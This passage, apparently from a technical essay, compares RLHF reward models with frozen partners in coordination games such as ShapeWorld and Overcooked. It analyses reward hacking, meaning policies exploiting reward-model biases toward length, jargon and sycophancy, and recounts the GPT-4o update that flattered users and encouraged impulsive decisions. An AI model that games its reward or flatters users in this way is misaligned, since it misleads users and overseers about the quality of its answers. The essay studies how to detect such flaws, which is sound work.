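The speakers in the two columns trained with different listeners, so this isn't a clean before-and-after comparison. Lazaridou and colleagues also used only one fixed listener, so the experiment can't separate that network's quirks from weaknesses that similar networks share.

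An earlier experiment gives an idea of how much drift helps. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, connected a French-to-English translator to an English-to-German one and trained the pair to produce correct German. The second translator kept learning, so it was not a frozen partner. The German's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, rose from 16.30 to 24.51, while the score of the English in the middle fell from 27.18 to 12.38. One model wrote "punk" in 15 of the 35 cases where the reference had "child". But training the second translator alone, with the English left as it was, had already brought the German to 22.37, so training both added only about two points.

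Rewarding the first translator for probable English, as judged by a language model trained on image captions, restored the English score to about 25. Adding a reward for sentences that matched the accompanying picture raised the score to 26.24. The language-model reward works roughly like a KL penalty, and the picture reward adds a second evaluator that uses different evidence.

### Tests with pretrained language models

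Wang and colleagues trained speakers that had never learned English, whereas RLHF starts from a policy that writes it fluently. A fluent speaker can still learn the peculiarities of particular listeners. *Know your audience* (Singh, Saxe and colleagues, 2022) gave a pretrained captioning model two frozen listeners and rewarded it when the first picked the right image and the second didn't. When the second listener saw images only in black and white, the speaker stopped naming objects and described only colour. On photographs, this made both listeners less accurate than at the start but widened the gap between them, which was all the reward measured. The captions stayed fairly natural, perhaps because training changed only a small connecting layer and left the language model unchanged.

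In *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues, 2025), the speaker, a small pretrained language model called T5, summarised a passage, and a frozen listener had to answer a question using only the summary. The reward was how closely the listener's answer matched the correct one. With no limit on length, the summaries grew from about half the length of the passage to more than 70%, closer to copying it. With a penalty for length, the speaker dropped words like "the" and "of". The listener hardly needed those words, since removing them from the original passages had lowered its performance only slightly. Grammar did not improve in any condition.

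Stöpler and colleagues say a fixed listener largely prevents drift, because it cannot adapt to the speaker's inventions. The 51,000-token result shows that this isn't enough if the speaker starts without a language and can say anything. Stöpler and colleagues didn't test their own speaker with a second listener, so it's unclear whether another listener would have handled the clipped summaries as well.

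Similar training now has practical uses. *CapRL* (2025) rewards an image-captioning model for how accurately a separate language model that can't see the image answers multiple-choice questions from the caption. *SafeCap* (2026) also sends its captions to a frozen text-only model. Giving either system's captions to a different text-only model would test them on a held-out listener. No one seems to have repeated the vocabulary experiment with language models of this generation.

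*Direct Preference Optimization for Adaptive Concept-based Explanations* (2025) found that bird descriptions optimised for neural listeners also helped people identify the species. However, the researchers chose the five species by how accurately the neural listeners recognised them, which left out the cases where people and networks were most likely to disagree.

The most recent evidence comes from a setting with no listener. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, trained small language models on school mathematics with a reward that depended only on the final answer. They trained each kind of model in five separate runs. In a test close to cross-play, models from four of the runs read part of the fifth's written reasoning, without the question, and guessed its answer. For Llama and Gemma, models trained by reinforcement learning were harder for one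 another to follow than models that had copied worked solutions. The reverse was true for Qwen, and most of its improvement had come from learning to stop after giving an answer.

Separate runs can diverge even when no frozen partner supplies the reward, unless the model itself counts as one, since it has to use its own reasoning to reach the answer. Poor cross-play between runs is therefore weak evidence of overfitting to a partner. Wang and colleagues' comparison is stronger evidence because the listener was the only source of reward.

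### How far the listener resembles a reward model

ShapeWorld is a toy problem, and the networks were tiny by current standards. Wang and colleagues also passed gradients back through the listener, so each of the speaker's updates used information about the listener's internals, while RLHF usually gives the policy only the score. This made a large difference in White and colleagues' experiments, where a speaker that learned only from success or failure did no better than a plain captioning model on ShapeWorld and learned nothing on the colour game. A policy in RLHF may find a scorer's weak points more slowly for the same reason. But Singh and colleagues' speaker received only a reward and still found the difference between its listeners.

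The ShapeWorld experiment did not involve people, as *LACIE* (2024), a later paper on training speakers with listeners, points out. The 36% can therefore be read in two ways. If the goal is a speaker that people can understand, the listener was a stand-in for people, and its 94% was as misleading as an inflated proxy score. But as a score in a cooperative game, the 94% was as genuine as a Hanabi score.

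The target also comes from the game, not the listener. Even the strangest utterance wins only if the listener can use it to identify which of three images is meant, so no single phrase could succeed in every game. A reward model that favours apologies has no such check, so the same apology can raise the score of every answer, whatever the question.

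## What difference does it make that a reward model scores but does not act?

The ShapeWorld listener both scored the speaker's words and acted in the game by picking an image, whereas a reward model only scores. Carroll and colleagues' *Overcooked* study is the closest coordination experiment to RLHF because its frozen partner, like a reward model, was a network trained on human data. However, that partner cooked alongside the agent instead of scoring its behavior.

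### A cloned cook

Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it, which earns the team 20 points. At each step a cook can move in one of four directions, stay still, or use whatever is in front of it. A game lasts 400 steps. There are five kitchens, called layouts:

- Cramped Room is so small that the cooks easily collide.
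- Asymmetric Advantages puts one cook in a better place to fill the pots and the other in a better place to serve.
- Coordination Ring is a loop, and the cooks have to travel between opposite corners.
- Forced Coordination gives one cook the onions and dishes and the other the pots and serving counter, so neither can serve a soup alone.
- Counter Circuit is a loop where passing onions over the counter is faster than carrying them round.

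For each layout, the researchers split 12 to 17 recorded games between two human models, one for the agent to practise with and a "proxy human" to test it. Both learned by behaviour cloning, which means predicting what a person did in each situation. The clones sometimes got stuck, for instance by walking into each other repeatedly, so the researchers made a clone act at random after three steps in the same place. They also trained several clones and chose a proxy that scored slightly higher than the practice model, since clones tend to play worse than the people they copy.

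So far this is much like RLHF, but here the partner also does some of the work. On most layouts, agents that trained with a competent human model from the start never became good cooks, because the human model was already earning points for the team. Carroll and colleagues had to begin with self-play and phase in the human model gradually, except on Forced Coordination, where no team scores unless both cooks work. A policy in RLHF can't rely on its partner's work in this way, because the reward model doesn't write any of the answer.

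### Team scores in the five kitchens

Carroll and colleagues present their scores as bar charts, but *LLM-Coordination* (2023), a later benchmark that tests language models as players, lists numbers for the same types of agent. Self-play agents paired with each other scored 198.8 in Cramped Room, 190.8 in Coordination Ring, 151.9 in Forced Coordination and 122.3 in Counter Circuit. The next table gives scores with the proxy human for each of the two starting positions. The imitation agent is a cloned human model used as a player.

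| Layout | Imitation agent | Agent trained with the human model |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 103.5 / 110.0 | 156.4 / 163.9 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 136.5 / 137.5 | 72.6 / 178.8 |
| Coordination Ring | 59.0 / 70.0 | 126.4 / 129.8 |
| Forced Coordination | 20.5 / 31.0 | 58.9 / 76.9 |
| Counter Circuit | 38.0 / 44.0 | 69.5 / 57.6 |

According to Carroll and colleagues, self-play agents struggled to match even the imitation agent when paired with the proxy. In Coordination Ring, that would mean dropping from nine or ten soups a game to about three.

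The 72.6 in Asymmetric Advantages is lower than the imitation agent's score. Carroll and colleagues report that in one role, training went badly and the agent left most of the work to the human model. The 72.6 probably comes from that role.

In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents used only the top pot, so they waited for someone to collect its soup while their human partner was filling the bottom one. In Cramped Room, they kept to one route to the serving counter even when a person was in the way. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) points out that in Coordination Ring, it works equally well for both cooks to go clockwise or both to go anticlockwise. Self-play agents usually relied on one direction for each part of the job, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2021)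 describes self-play agents getting stuck with people in Forced Coordination more often than an agent trained with a varied population.

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people, each of whom played all five layouts with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model beat both types trained without human data in three layouts and roughly tied with the better of them in the other two. Its overall lead over self-play was statistically significant (p = 0.01) after the researchers removed 41 games in which people made no real effort to cook and mostly watched the agent or got in its way, perhaps to see what would break it. With those games included, the lead was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

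The human model also imitated its subjects imperfectly. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared how each pair divided the deliveries and the onions in the clones' games and in the original recordings, and found that the clones covered only part of the human range. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) suggests that the recorded games ran too fast for people to react properly. If so, the clones learned some habits that came from the speed of the game.

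### Moves that change the game

The cloned cook can change the agent's next situation, for example by blocking a corridor. A reward model has no such influence, because it scores the answer only after it is complete. A language model writes its answer in many steps, but every word comes from the policy.

A teammate's mistakes can build up within a game. When Carroll and colleagues' planning agent got stuck with the proxy, the two often stayed in a loop until the game ended and earned little or no reward. A reward model can give an answer the wrong score, but it can't get the policy stuck partway through generating one.

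*Optimal Behavior Prior* (Yang, Carroll and Dragan, 2022) notes that training a best response to a human model rewards the agent for exploiting the model's biases, by steering play into situations that don't come up when people play together. This is much like a policy moving towards text that the reward model wasn't trained on. But a strange move by the human model affects everything that follows in the game, while a mistaken score affects nothing else until the training algorithm uses it to update the policy.

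A teammate also limits J(π, μ), the team's average reward:

J(π, μ) ≤ max over π′ of J(π′, μ) ≤ max over π′ and μ′ of J(π′, μ′)

The middle term is the score a best response gets with this particular partner, and the last is the score the best possible team could get. Carroll and colleagues estimated the middle term by training an agent with the proxy. Even that pair scored lower than self-play agents did with each other, because the proxy was a weaker player than they were. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* makes the same point about Forced Coordination, where the weaker of the two agents limits the team.

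This makes a low score with a new teammate difficult to interpret. In Forced Coordination, the agent trained with the human model scored at most 76.9 with the proxy, about half of what a self-play pair scored. Poor adaptation to the proxy may explain some of the 75-point gap, but no team that included the proxy could have closed the gap completely.

The true reward r*(x, y) depends on the prompt and the answer, not on the reward model. A bad reward model can train the policy to write bad answers, but it can't make a given answer worse. So swapping reward models is a slightly cleaner test than swapping teammates. A held-out reward model may score an answer wrongly, but a new teammate can lower the team's true reward by playing badly.

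### Working out who the partner is

In a game, an agent gets evidence about its partner from the partner's actions. In the Coordination Ring, one step by the other cook is a strong hint about which way that cook is going. Carroll and colleagues' agent had no memory, but it could see the whole kitchen and tended to adapt to the person's choice of route when it carried onions.

An agent with memory can learn much more. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a signalling game of 16 rounds. In each round, a sender sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals. A guesser sees the signal and either names a number, scoring 1 if right and −1 if wrong, or declines to guess and scores 0. The game then reveals the number. Each pair trained by self-play develops its own code, so a guesser from one pair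 can't interpret the signals of a sender from another.

Suppose every one-to-one code is equally likely and the sender always sends a signal. A guesser without memory would be right a quarter of the time and average −0.5 per round if it guessed, so it should bail out every time and score 0. A guesser with memory can bail out when it first sees a signal, remember the number the game reveals, and get that signal right from then on. After three different signals, it can work out the fourth by elimination. It would bail out of about three rounds and score about 13.

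A guesser may not learn to use the evidence it has about its partner. Ni and colleagues found that as the pool of senders grew, a single guesser trained with all of them settled on one fixed, general-purpose policy. Their alternative sorts partners into groups, trains a specialist for each group, and chooses a specialist based on what the new partner seems to be trying to do. In *Overcooked*, with the whole kitchen visible, it matched or beat the single agent in six of seven layouts.

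In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, to play a game and also predict its next state, which requires anticipating its partner. The network's internal state came to reflect the partner's skill, and without the prediction task its cross-play scores clearly fell. In a test with 73 people on two layouts, it scored significantly higher than five other methods, and people rated it the most adaptable.

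A policy that answers a single prompt gets no comparable evidence about its scorer. It reads the prompt and writes one answer, and the score comes too late to affect that answer. With one frozen reward model there is nothing to work out anyway. But suppose the developers draw one of k reward models at random for each answer, and the prompt gives no clue as to which. The best the policy can do is write the answer with the highest average score:

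max over y of (1/k) Σⱼ rⱼ(x, y) ≤ (1/k) Σⱼ max over y of rⱼ(x, y)

The right-hand side is what the policy could score if it were told each time which reward model would score its answer. Suppose one reward model scores a brief answer 2 and a detailed answer 0, the other does the reverse, and both score a medium-length answer 1.2. With that information, the policy would average 2. Without it, the policy should write the medium-length answer every time and score 1.2.

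So the fixed, general-purpose policy that disappointed Ni and colleagues is the best available one here. It may also be what the developers want. An agent that identifies its teammate can use the knowledge to serve more soup, whereas a policy that identified its scorer could tailor each answer to that scorer's flaws. (This protection would weaken if prompts gave away which reward model was in use, or if the policy saw scores during a longer task.)

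### After training

After training, developers usually release the policy without the reward model. Best-of-n sampling is an exception, because it needs the reward model to choose each answer.

Like a reward model, Carroll and colleagues' human model was dropped after training, but a person took its place, carrying onions and getting in the way much as the model had. Nobody takes the reward model's place in that sense. A chatbot's user may judge the answer, but the answer is already written, and its quality doesn't depend on the score the reward model would have given it.

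A teammate in the game can also make up for some of the agent's faults. Carroll and colleagues guess that this is why self-play agents did less badly with people than with the proxy. People learned during the game how the agent behaved and stayed out of its way on the route to the serving counter, which the proxy couldn't do. The agent trained with the human model gained less from this, partly because people had less to get used to. It had also trained with a partner that never adapted, so it couldn't learn to take advantage of one that did.

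A frozen reward model can't adjust in this way, and it wouldn't help if it could. If two cooks get used to each other, they serve more soup. If a reward model got used to a policy's padding, the score would go up and the answers would still be padded. (Developers do sometimes retrain the reward model on fresh human judgements, which changes the arrangement.)

### Is there an equilibrium?

Researchers often explain overfitting to a partner in terms of equilibria. A pair of policies (π, μ) is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing policy alone. In a cooperative game, where both players receive J, this means

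J(π, μ) ≥ J(π′, μ) for every π′, and J(π, μ) ≥ J(π, μ′) for every μ′

Coordination Ring has two obvious equilibria. Suppose cooks who go the same way earn 1 and cooks who go opposite ways earn 0:

| | Partner goes clockwise | Partner goes anticlockwise |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goes clockwise | 1 | 0 |
| Agent goes anticlockwise | 0 | 1 |

Either direction works if both cooks choose it, but a cook who switches alone causes a collision. As in the lever game, chance may decide which direction self-play settles on, a problem called equilibrium selection.

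Carroll and colleagues thought that training on many layouts might push self-play agents towards more general habits. Zhang and colleagues found that different conventions still form. When holding an onion just below a pot in Counter Circuit, some of their self-play agents tended to move left, while others tended to move up or use the pot. In a simpler game, where two agents must meet at one of two goals, a self-play agent trained on many goal positions coped with new positions but did noticeably worse with new partners.

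The second condition for an equilibrium requires the other player to have alternatives μ′ and a payoff by which to compare them. A frozen reward model has neither. It is a fixed function from text to numbers and receives no payoff for high or accurate scores. The policy can be a best response to the reward model, but there is no equilibrium to select because the two can't be best responses to each other.

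If the reward model's missing payoff were defined as the score it gave, its best choice would be to give every answer an enormous score. If the payoff were its accuracy, pursuing it would mean changing its weights, so it would no longer be frozen. One could instead treat the reward model as a player with exactly one option. The second condition would then hold automatically, and the equilibrium would be whichever answer scores highest, so finding it would be ordinary optimisation.

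Tied scores don't bring the selection problem back, because the policy can switch between top-scoring answers by itself without lowering its score.

A policy and its reward model therefore have not settled on a bad convention together. Chance can still affect the result, since different labels or a different random initialization would have produced a different reward model. But that chance came in before the policy began training, and the policy had no part in it.

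### Frozen partners don't choose either

One objection is that training with any frozen partner is just as one-sided as training against a reward model. If the frozen partner always goes clockwise, only the left-hand column of the table remains, and the agent gets 1 for going clockwise and 0 for going anticlockwise. A reward model that gave those scores to "clockwise" and "anticlockwise" would give the agent the same problem. The frozen partner has no alternatives during training, and whether it gains anything makes no difference. A policy can be a best response to a partner that isn't responding well to anyone.

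This is correct as a description of the training algorithm. The difference is in where the partner's habits came from and what an agent gains by following them.

If the partner came from a finished self-play run, going clockwise was a best response to its old teammate, which also went clockwise. An agent that learns to go clockwise takes that teammate's place in an existing equilibrium. The missing column was once a real option, and a pair that had settled on it would have done equally well.

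If the partner is trained to imitate people, its habits may come from human custom. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) gives some evidence of this from Hanabi. Its human proxies began as clones of human players and were then improved with a regularised form of reinforcement learning. In three-player games, the original clones scored zero 71% of the time, compared with 0.3% for the improved proxies. Proxies with different network designs and different amounts of regularisation also scored consistently when paired with one another, which suggests that their strategies were compatible. By contrast, the SAD agents, trained without human data, had averaged 2.52 points with partners from other runs. A habit learned from one of these human proxies therefore has a good chance of working with another.

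Following the partner's habit also earns real reward. Going clockwise gets soup served because the other cook goes clockwise too. But an apology doesn't make an answer more useful just because a reward model gives it a high score.

The reply doesn't cover everything an agent learns from a frozen partner. People make mistakes, so their behaviour need not be an equilibrium. Carroll and colleagues contrast their method with earlier work that assumed the new partners had already settled on an equilibrium for the agent to join. Some of what their clones did, such as repeatedly walking into each other, was neither a custom nor a sensible response to anyone. An agent that learns to work round a clone's tendency to get stuck will serve more soup with that clone. If people don't get stuck in the same way, what it learned won't help with them, and the agent has learned from an error in the clone much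 as a policy learns from an error in a flawed reward model.

Human conventions also help an agent only with partners that follow them. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested agents with a held-out partner that had trained only with other artificial agents. In most layouts, an agent trained on a deliberately varied set of conventions, without human data, did better with this partner than Carroll and colleagues' agent did.

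## Does the policy exploit arbitrary conventions or systematic biases?

A policy and a frozen reward model can't settle on a convention together, but the reward model may have flaws that are just as arbitrary. One reward model might, by an accident of training, overrate answers containing the word "indeed", while another, trained from a different random start, might overrate "moreover". Other flaws would recur across training runs. If the labellers favoured long answers, every reward model trained on their labels will tend to overrate length.

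Conventions in games vary between training runs, much as the choice between "indeed" and "moreover" does. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained two agents to use as test partners, each with a different code for hints. If the red 1 and red 2 are on the table and Rank Bot's partner draws the red 3, Rank Bot hints "3" to get the card played. Color Bot tends to hint colours instead, and either code works with a partner who shares it.

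Separate training runs settle on different arbitrary conventions because other conventions would have worked equally well. A systematic bias comes from something the runs share, such as the labels, the people who gave them or the pretrained network, so it has the same direction in every run.

### Ten equally poor answers

Suppose a policy can give ten equally poor answers to a prompt, each with a true reward of 0. Every reward model scores nine of them correctly and overrates the other by 3 points.

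In case A, each reward model overrates an answer picked at random. The policy finds the one its own reward model overrates and scores 3. Another reward model has a one in ten chance of overrating the same answer, so the average score from held-out reward models is 0.3. In case B, every reward model overrates the longest answer. The policy chooses it and scores 3 with its own reward model and with all the held-out ones.

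| | Case A: random answer overrated | Case B: longest answer overrated |
|---|---|---|
| Score from the training reward model | 3 | 3 |
| Average score from held-out reward models | 0.3 | 3 |
| True reward | 0 | 0 |
| Chance that a second training run gives the same answer | 10% | 100% |

The policy does equally badly in both cases, but changing the reward model reveals this only in case A. In case B, the policy gets the same test result as one whose answer is really worth 3.

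Case A is close to the lever game, except that finding the reward model's favourite answer earns no true reward.

### Length bias in three kinds of labels

Researchers have known about the bias towards long answers for years. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured it with three kinds of preference labels: human choices between answers to general questions, upvotes on a technical Q&A site, and labels made by prompting a language model for better and worse replies. They trained a reward model on each and then a policy with 7 billion parameters.

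To separate the effect of length from everything else, they sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared scores before and after training within each band. At most 20 tokens of extra length could contribute to any gain within a band.

| Source of labels | Average length before and after training | Share of the score gain not due to length | How often the labels favour the longer answer |
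|---|---|---|---|
| People's choices | 100 / 230 tokens | 2% | 55.7% |
| Upvotes | 203 / 257 tokens | 53% | 59.6% |
| Automatic labels | 59 / 94 tokens | 27% | 63.1% |

The 2% estimate is shaky because answers to general questions grew so much longer during training that few length bands contained answers from both before and after. With a stronger KL penalty, the lengths overlapped more and the share of the gain not explained by length rose to 15%, which still leaves length responsible for most of the gain.

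Singhal and colleagues then dropped the reward model and rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. Language models acting as simulated judges compared the results with the starting model's answers. On general questions, the policy trained for length won 56% of comparisons and the policy trained with a reward model won 58%. On the automatic labels, the figures were 64% and 63%. The judges may have favored longer answers too, but they didn't choose on length alone. When the researchers picked the longest of eight answers from the starting model, it won only 48% of comparisons on general questions, even though these answers were longer on average than those of the policy trained for length.

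People chose the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, yet the scores of the reward model trained on their choices had a correlation of 0.72 with length. The reward models learned little from most of the comparisons. They made confident predictions mainly where they could rely on length, and many of their confident mistakes came from relying on it. When the researchers balanced the human labels so that length no longer predicted the preferred answer, the correlation disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy also fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Balancing the automatic labels hardly reduced the correlation.

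The bias pointed the same way for all three sources of labels, as in case B. A developer who trained on one of these reward models and tested with another would probably have seen the longer answers score well on both. (All the reward models came from the same pretrained network, which may have contributed to the agreement.)

### Changing one feature at a time

A longer answer may be better because it contains more information, so testing whether a reward model overrates length requires comparing its scores with people's judgments of the same extra length. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for five features of text written by language models: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). The paper's subtitle uses "idiosyncratic" to mean that these biases are typical of machine-written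 text, not unique to one reward model.

For each feature, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrite the result to remove the exaggeration. They compared the two rewrites with each other, so side effects of rewriting should roughly cancel. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They also evaluated the same pairs with four reward models, all trained on one public collection of preference data, and with three commercial language models acting as judges.

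On average, the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of pairs, and for jargon and vagueness they differed more than half the time. Across the five features, having more of a feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices, a clear preference, whereas people slightly disfavored these features (−0.12).

A strong preference isn't necessarily a bias, because people may share it. In the most lopsided result Bharadwaj and colleagues highlight, the reward models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but people liked the lists about as much, and the models disagreed with people on only about 15% of pairs. The models' preference for verbose answers was weaker, at 60.1%, but matched people's choices less well.

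On sycophancy, the reward models chose the flattering version about as often as people did, though often in different pairs. The language-model judges chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. So replacing one of these reward models with a language-model judge would have made sycophancy worse.

Some of the bias seems to come from the labels. In a sample of 2,500 training comparisons where only one answer used jargon, the labellers chose that answer 54.4% of the time. As with length, the reward models leaned much further in the same direction. Bharadwaj and colleagues also retrained the reward models with added examples in which a good answer was preferred to an exaggerated version of a worse one. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length, and it rose slightly for lists and sycophancy.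 This shows that different data can reduce some of these biases, though not that the original data was their only source.

Labels can't fully explain these biases, because the three commercial judges came from different companies and also overrated vague and verbose answers. Wang and colleagues offer a more general explanation in their survey of reward hacking. A reward model has to compress many qualities into one number, and this compression preserves easily detected features, such as length and a polite tone, better than truthfulness. If that's right, even reward models with no data in common would tend to make similar mistakes.

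### The GPT-4o update

People can share a bias too, as OpenAI discovered in 2025 after updating GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, could see by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

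The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes give a thumbs-up because an answer agrees with them. OpenAI believes this signal, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

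Before release, automatic evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released it because of the users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision.

The trial users were new evaluators, but they probably liked agreeable answers about as much as the users whose feedback went into training. A larger trial of the same kind might only have produced the same wrong answer with more precision. The expert testers came closer to the right answer because they compared the model with a written description of how it should behave, rather than just asking themselves whether they liked it.

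It's unclear how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and it described its explanation as an early assessment. The episode is also somewhat at odds with the results of Bharadwaj and colleagues, whose paid raters showed no overall preference for flattery. But those raters were comparing two answers to a stranger's question, and one was flattering in a fairly obvious way. Someone who has just confided in a chatbot may feel differently about being told they are right.

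### Errors that belong to one reward model

Some exploits behave like conventions. The clearest case is the ShapeWorld speaker with 51,000 tokens. A listener with different random starting values would probably have led it to different nonsense, so its language was as arbitrary as a Hanabi code.

The split-data experiment by Bai and colleagues suggests that ordinary reward models also have arbitrary flaws. A preference the labellers shared should have affected both reward models, so it can't explain why the policy's gains on one stopped carrying over to the other. The likely causes are chance differences between the two sets of labels or the two training runs, though we can't tell from the scores alone what the policy was exploiting.

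Which type of error matters more probably depends on how far the policy has moved from the labelled answers. Close to them, the reward models have learned the same patterns, including the labellers' tastes. Further away, the labels constrain the scores less, so the scores depend more on chance. But reward models built from the same pretrained network may go wrong in similar ways even there, and Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found exploits that still work when several reward models are combined. An RLHF policy usually stays closer to ordinary text than the ShapeWorld speaker did, so shared biases are likely to matter more for it.

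A reward model can also have both types of error at once, and the larger error can hide the other. In a variant of the ten-answer example, every reward model overrates the longest answer by 2 points and one of the other nine, picked at random for each model, by 3. The policy chooses the answer that scores 3, and held-out reward models give that answer an average of 0.33, which looks just like case A. But if the developer then trains the policy against the average of many reward models, each of the nine shorter answers scores about 0.33 and the longest still scores 2, so the policy switches to the longest answer.

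### A real teammate and a real convention

In a cooperative game, it helps if everyone makes the same arbitrary choice. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* tested five language models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, by having them write programs that play short games with independently written partners. Some agents made matching choices and others didn't.

In the game Cat & Dog, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob, who is behind a wall, guesses which it is. A correct guess earns the team 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can turn on a light that Bob sees, or leave it off, without losing points. She can also remove the wall, which takes 5 points from the team's score. Either player can instead end the game for a point or less. If both players know that "on" means cat, they earn 10 points, and the opposite code works equally well. If Bob is equally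 likely to use either code, a guess based on the light earns 0 points on average. With a stranger, Alice should therefore remove the wall, which guarantees 5 points.

A second game, Tiny Hanabi Fixed, has a similar structure. The first player has card 1 or card 2 and can reveal which by playing A or C. Two opposite codes both earn 10, and playing B earns a safe 8. The next table gives average scores over the five models:

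| Game | Program plays both roles | Two programs by the same model | Programs by different models | Safe option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat & Dog | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 | 5 |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | 9.87 | 9.53 | 9.53 | 8 |

In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, the programs matched alphabetical order to numerical order, so A meant card 1 and C meant card 2. The reverse would have been just as good, but because nearly all of them had the same habit, they beat the safe option even with strangers. In Cat & Dog, the habit led to different codes. Some programs put cat first in the alphabet and paired it with "on", while others read "off" and "on" as 0 and 1 and paired cat with "off". (In German the order of the animals would flip, since *Hund* comes before *Katze*.)

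A shared habit therefore has opposite effects in the two settings. Programs that all favour alphabetical order earn real points together, but when reward models all favour long answers, their policies gain nothing of value and the bias is harder to find because the models' scores agree.

The habit doesn't always help in games, either. In the original Tiny Hanabi, only the reverse code earns the full 10. Some programs followed the payoffs and others followed the alphabet, and pairs of different models scored 6.48 on average.

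The results for individual models complicate the distinction between conventions and biases. In Cat & Dog, separately written Gemini programs scored a perfect 10 with each other but averaged −1.63 with other models' programs. The Gemini programs all used the same convention, so a researcher who compared only those programs couldn't have told that it was arbitrary. Claude's programs averaged −7.50 even with each other. The samples are small, at six programs per model, but they show that an error can be systematic within one family of evaluators and arbitrary across families. Similarly, a bias in one set of labels looks systematic until someone tests with labels that don't have it.

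Conventions are easier to remove because the rules of the game can reveal them. Anyone who reads the rules of Cat & Dog can see that the two codes are interchangeable. When the researchers added a short instruction to avoid signals that an equivalent code could replace, the average score between different models rose from −0.51 to 4.46, while the score of programs playing both roles fell to 5.50. Long and short answers aren't interchangeable, so we can't tell from the task how much credit length deserves.

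More capable models don't reliably avoid the problem without such an instruction. Claude Opus 5 removed the wall in 74% of trials, but GPT-5.6 Sol in only 11%, when each played as Alice one move at a time with high reasoning effort.

### Which test for which error?

Changing the reward model is the right test for arbitrary flaws, and the developer doesn't need to know what the flaw is. But the replacement has to differ from the original in whatever caused the flaw. Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, show how much this matters in Hanabi. They trained 30 self-play agents, tried all 900 pairings and measured how often each new partner would have made the same move as the agent's training partner. Teams scored higher when the two partners' moves matched more often, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.91. An agent with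 very arbitrary conventions can therefore pass cross-play if the test partner resembles the old one. A reward model retrained on the same labels from the same pretrained network also resembles the original, so it can expose only flaws that differ by chance between the two training runs.

The better test for biases in the labels is to change one feature of an answer and ask people whether the answer has improved, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did. If those people share the bias, the developer needs a standard other than their immediate preferences, such as a written specification applied by experts.

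| Source of the error | Reward model retrained on the same labels | Reward model trained on other labels | Ordinary human raters | Test aimed at the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance in one training run | Usually exposes it | Usually exposes it | Usually expose it | Works only if someone suspects the feature |
| Bias in one set of labels | Misses it | Exposes it unless the other labels share it | Expose it unless they share it | Exposes it |
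| Bias that most raters share | Misses it | Probably misses it | Miss it | Exposes it if the standard doesn't depend on their preferences |

A targeted test requires someone to think of the feature first. Developers can look for candidates by training several policies against different reward models and checking which changes the policies share. If all of them start writing longer answers, the cause is unlikely to be an accident in one reward model. The added length could still be a real improvement, so the developer would then need to compare long and short versions of the same answers. For mathematics and other tasks where a program can check the answers, a fall in accuracy reveals the problem even if nobody has guessed what the policy is exploiting.

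## Do reward-model ensembles work like populations of training partners?

A policy that trains with several counterparts has less to gain from the peculiarities of any one of them. Coordination researchers use this idea when they train an agent with a population of partners, and RLHF researchers use it when they combine the scores of several reward models, called an ensemble, into one training signal. The two objectives look nearly the same when written as formulas, but an ensemble helps by cancelling or discounting its members' mistakes, while a population can also teach an agent to work out who it is playing with.

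### Fictitious Co-Play

A widely used population method is Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), which *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* introduced for *Overcooked*. FCP first trained 32 self-play agents that differed only in their random seeds. Because the runs were independent, the agents could settle on different conventions, such as which way to circle the kitchen. FCP then kept three checkpoints (copies saved during training) of each agent: the untrained agent, the finished agent, and the one whose score came closest to half the final score. The 32 training runs therefore produced 96 partners with different habits and levels of skill.

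They then froze all 96 partners and trained a new agent as the best response to the whole pool, drawing a partner at random for each game. Because the frozen partners couldn't adapt to the new agent, it had to adapt to them. Its network had a memory, so it could use what a partner had done earlier in the game.

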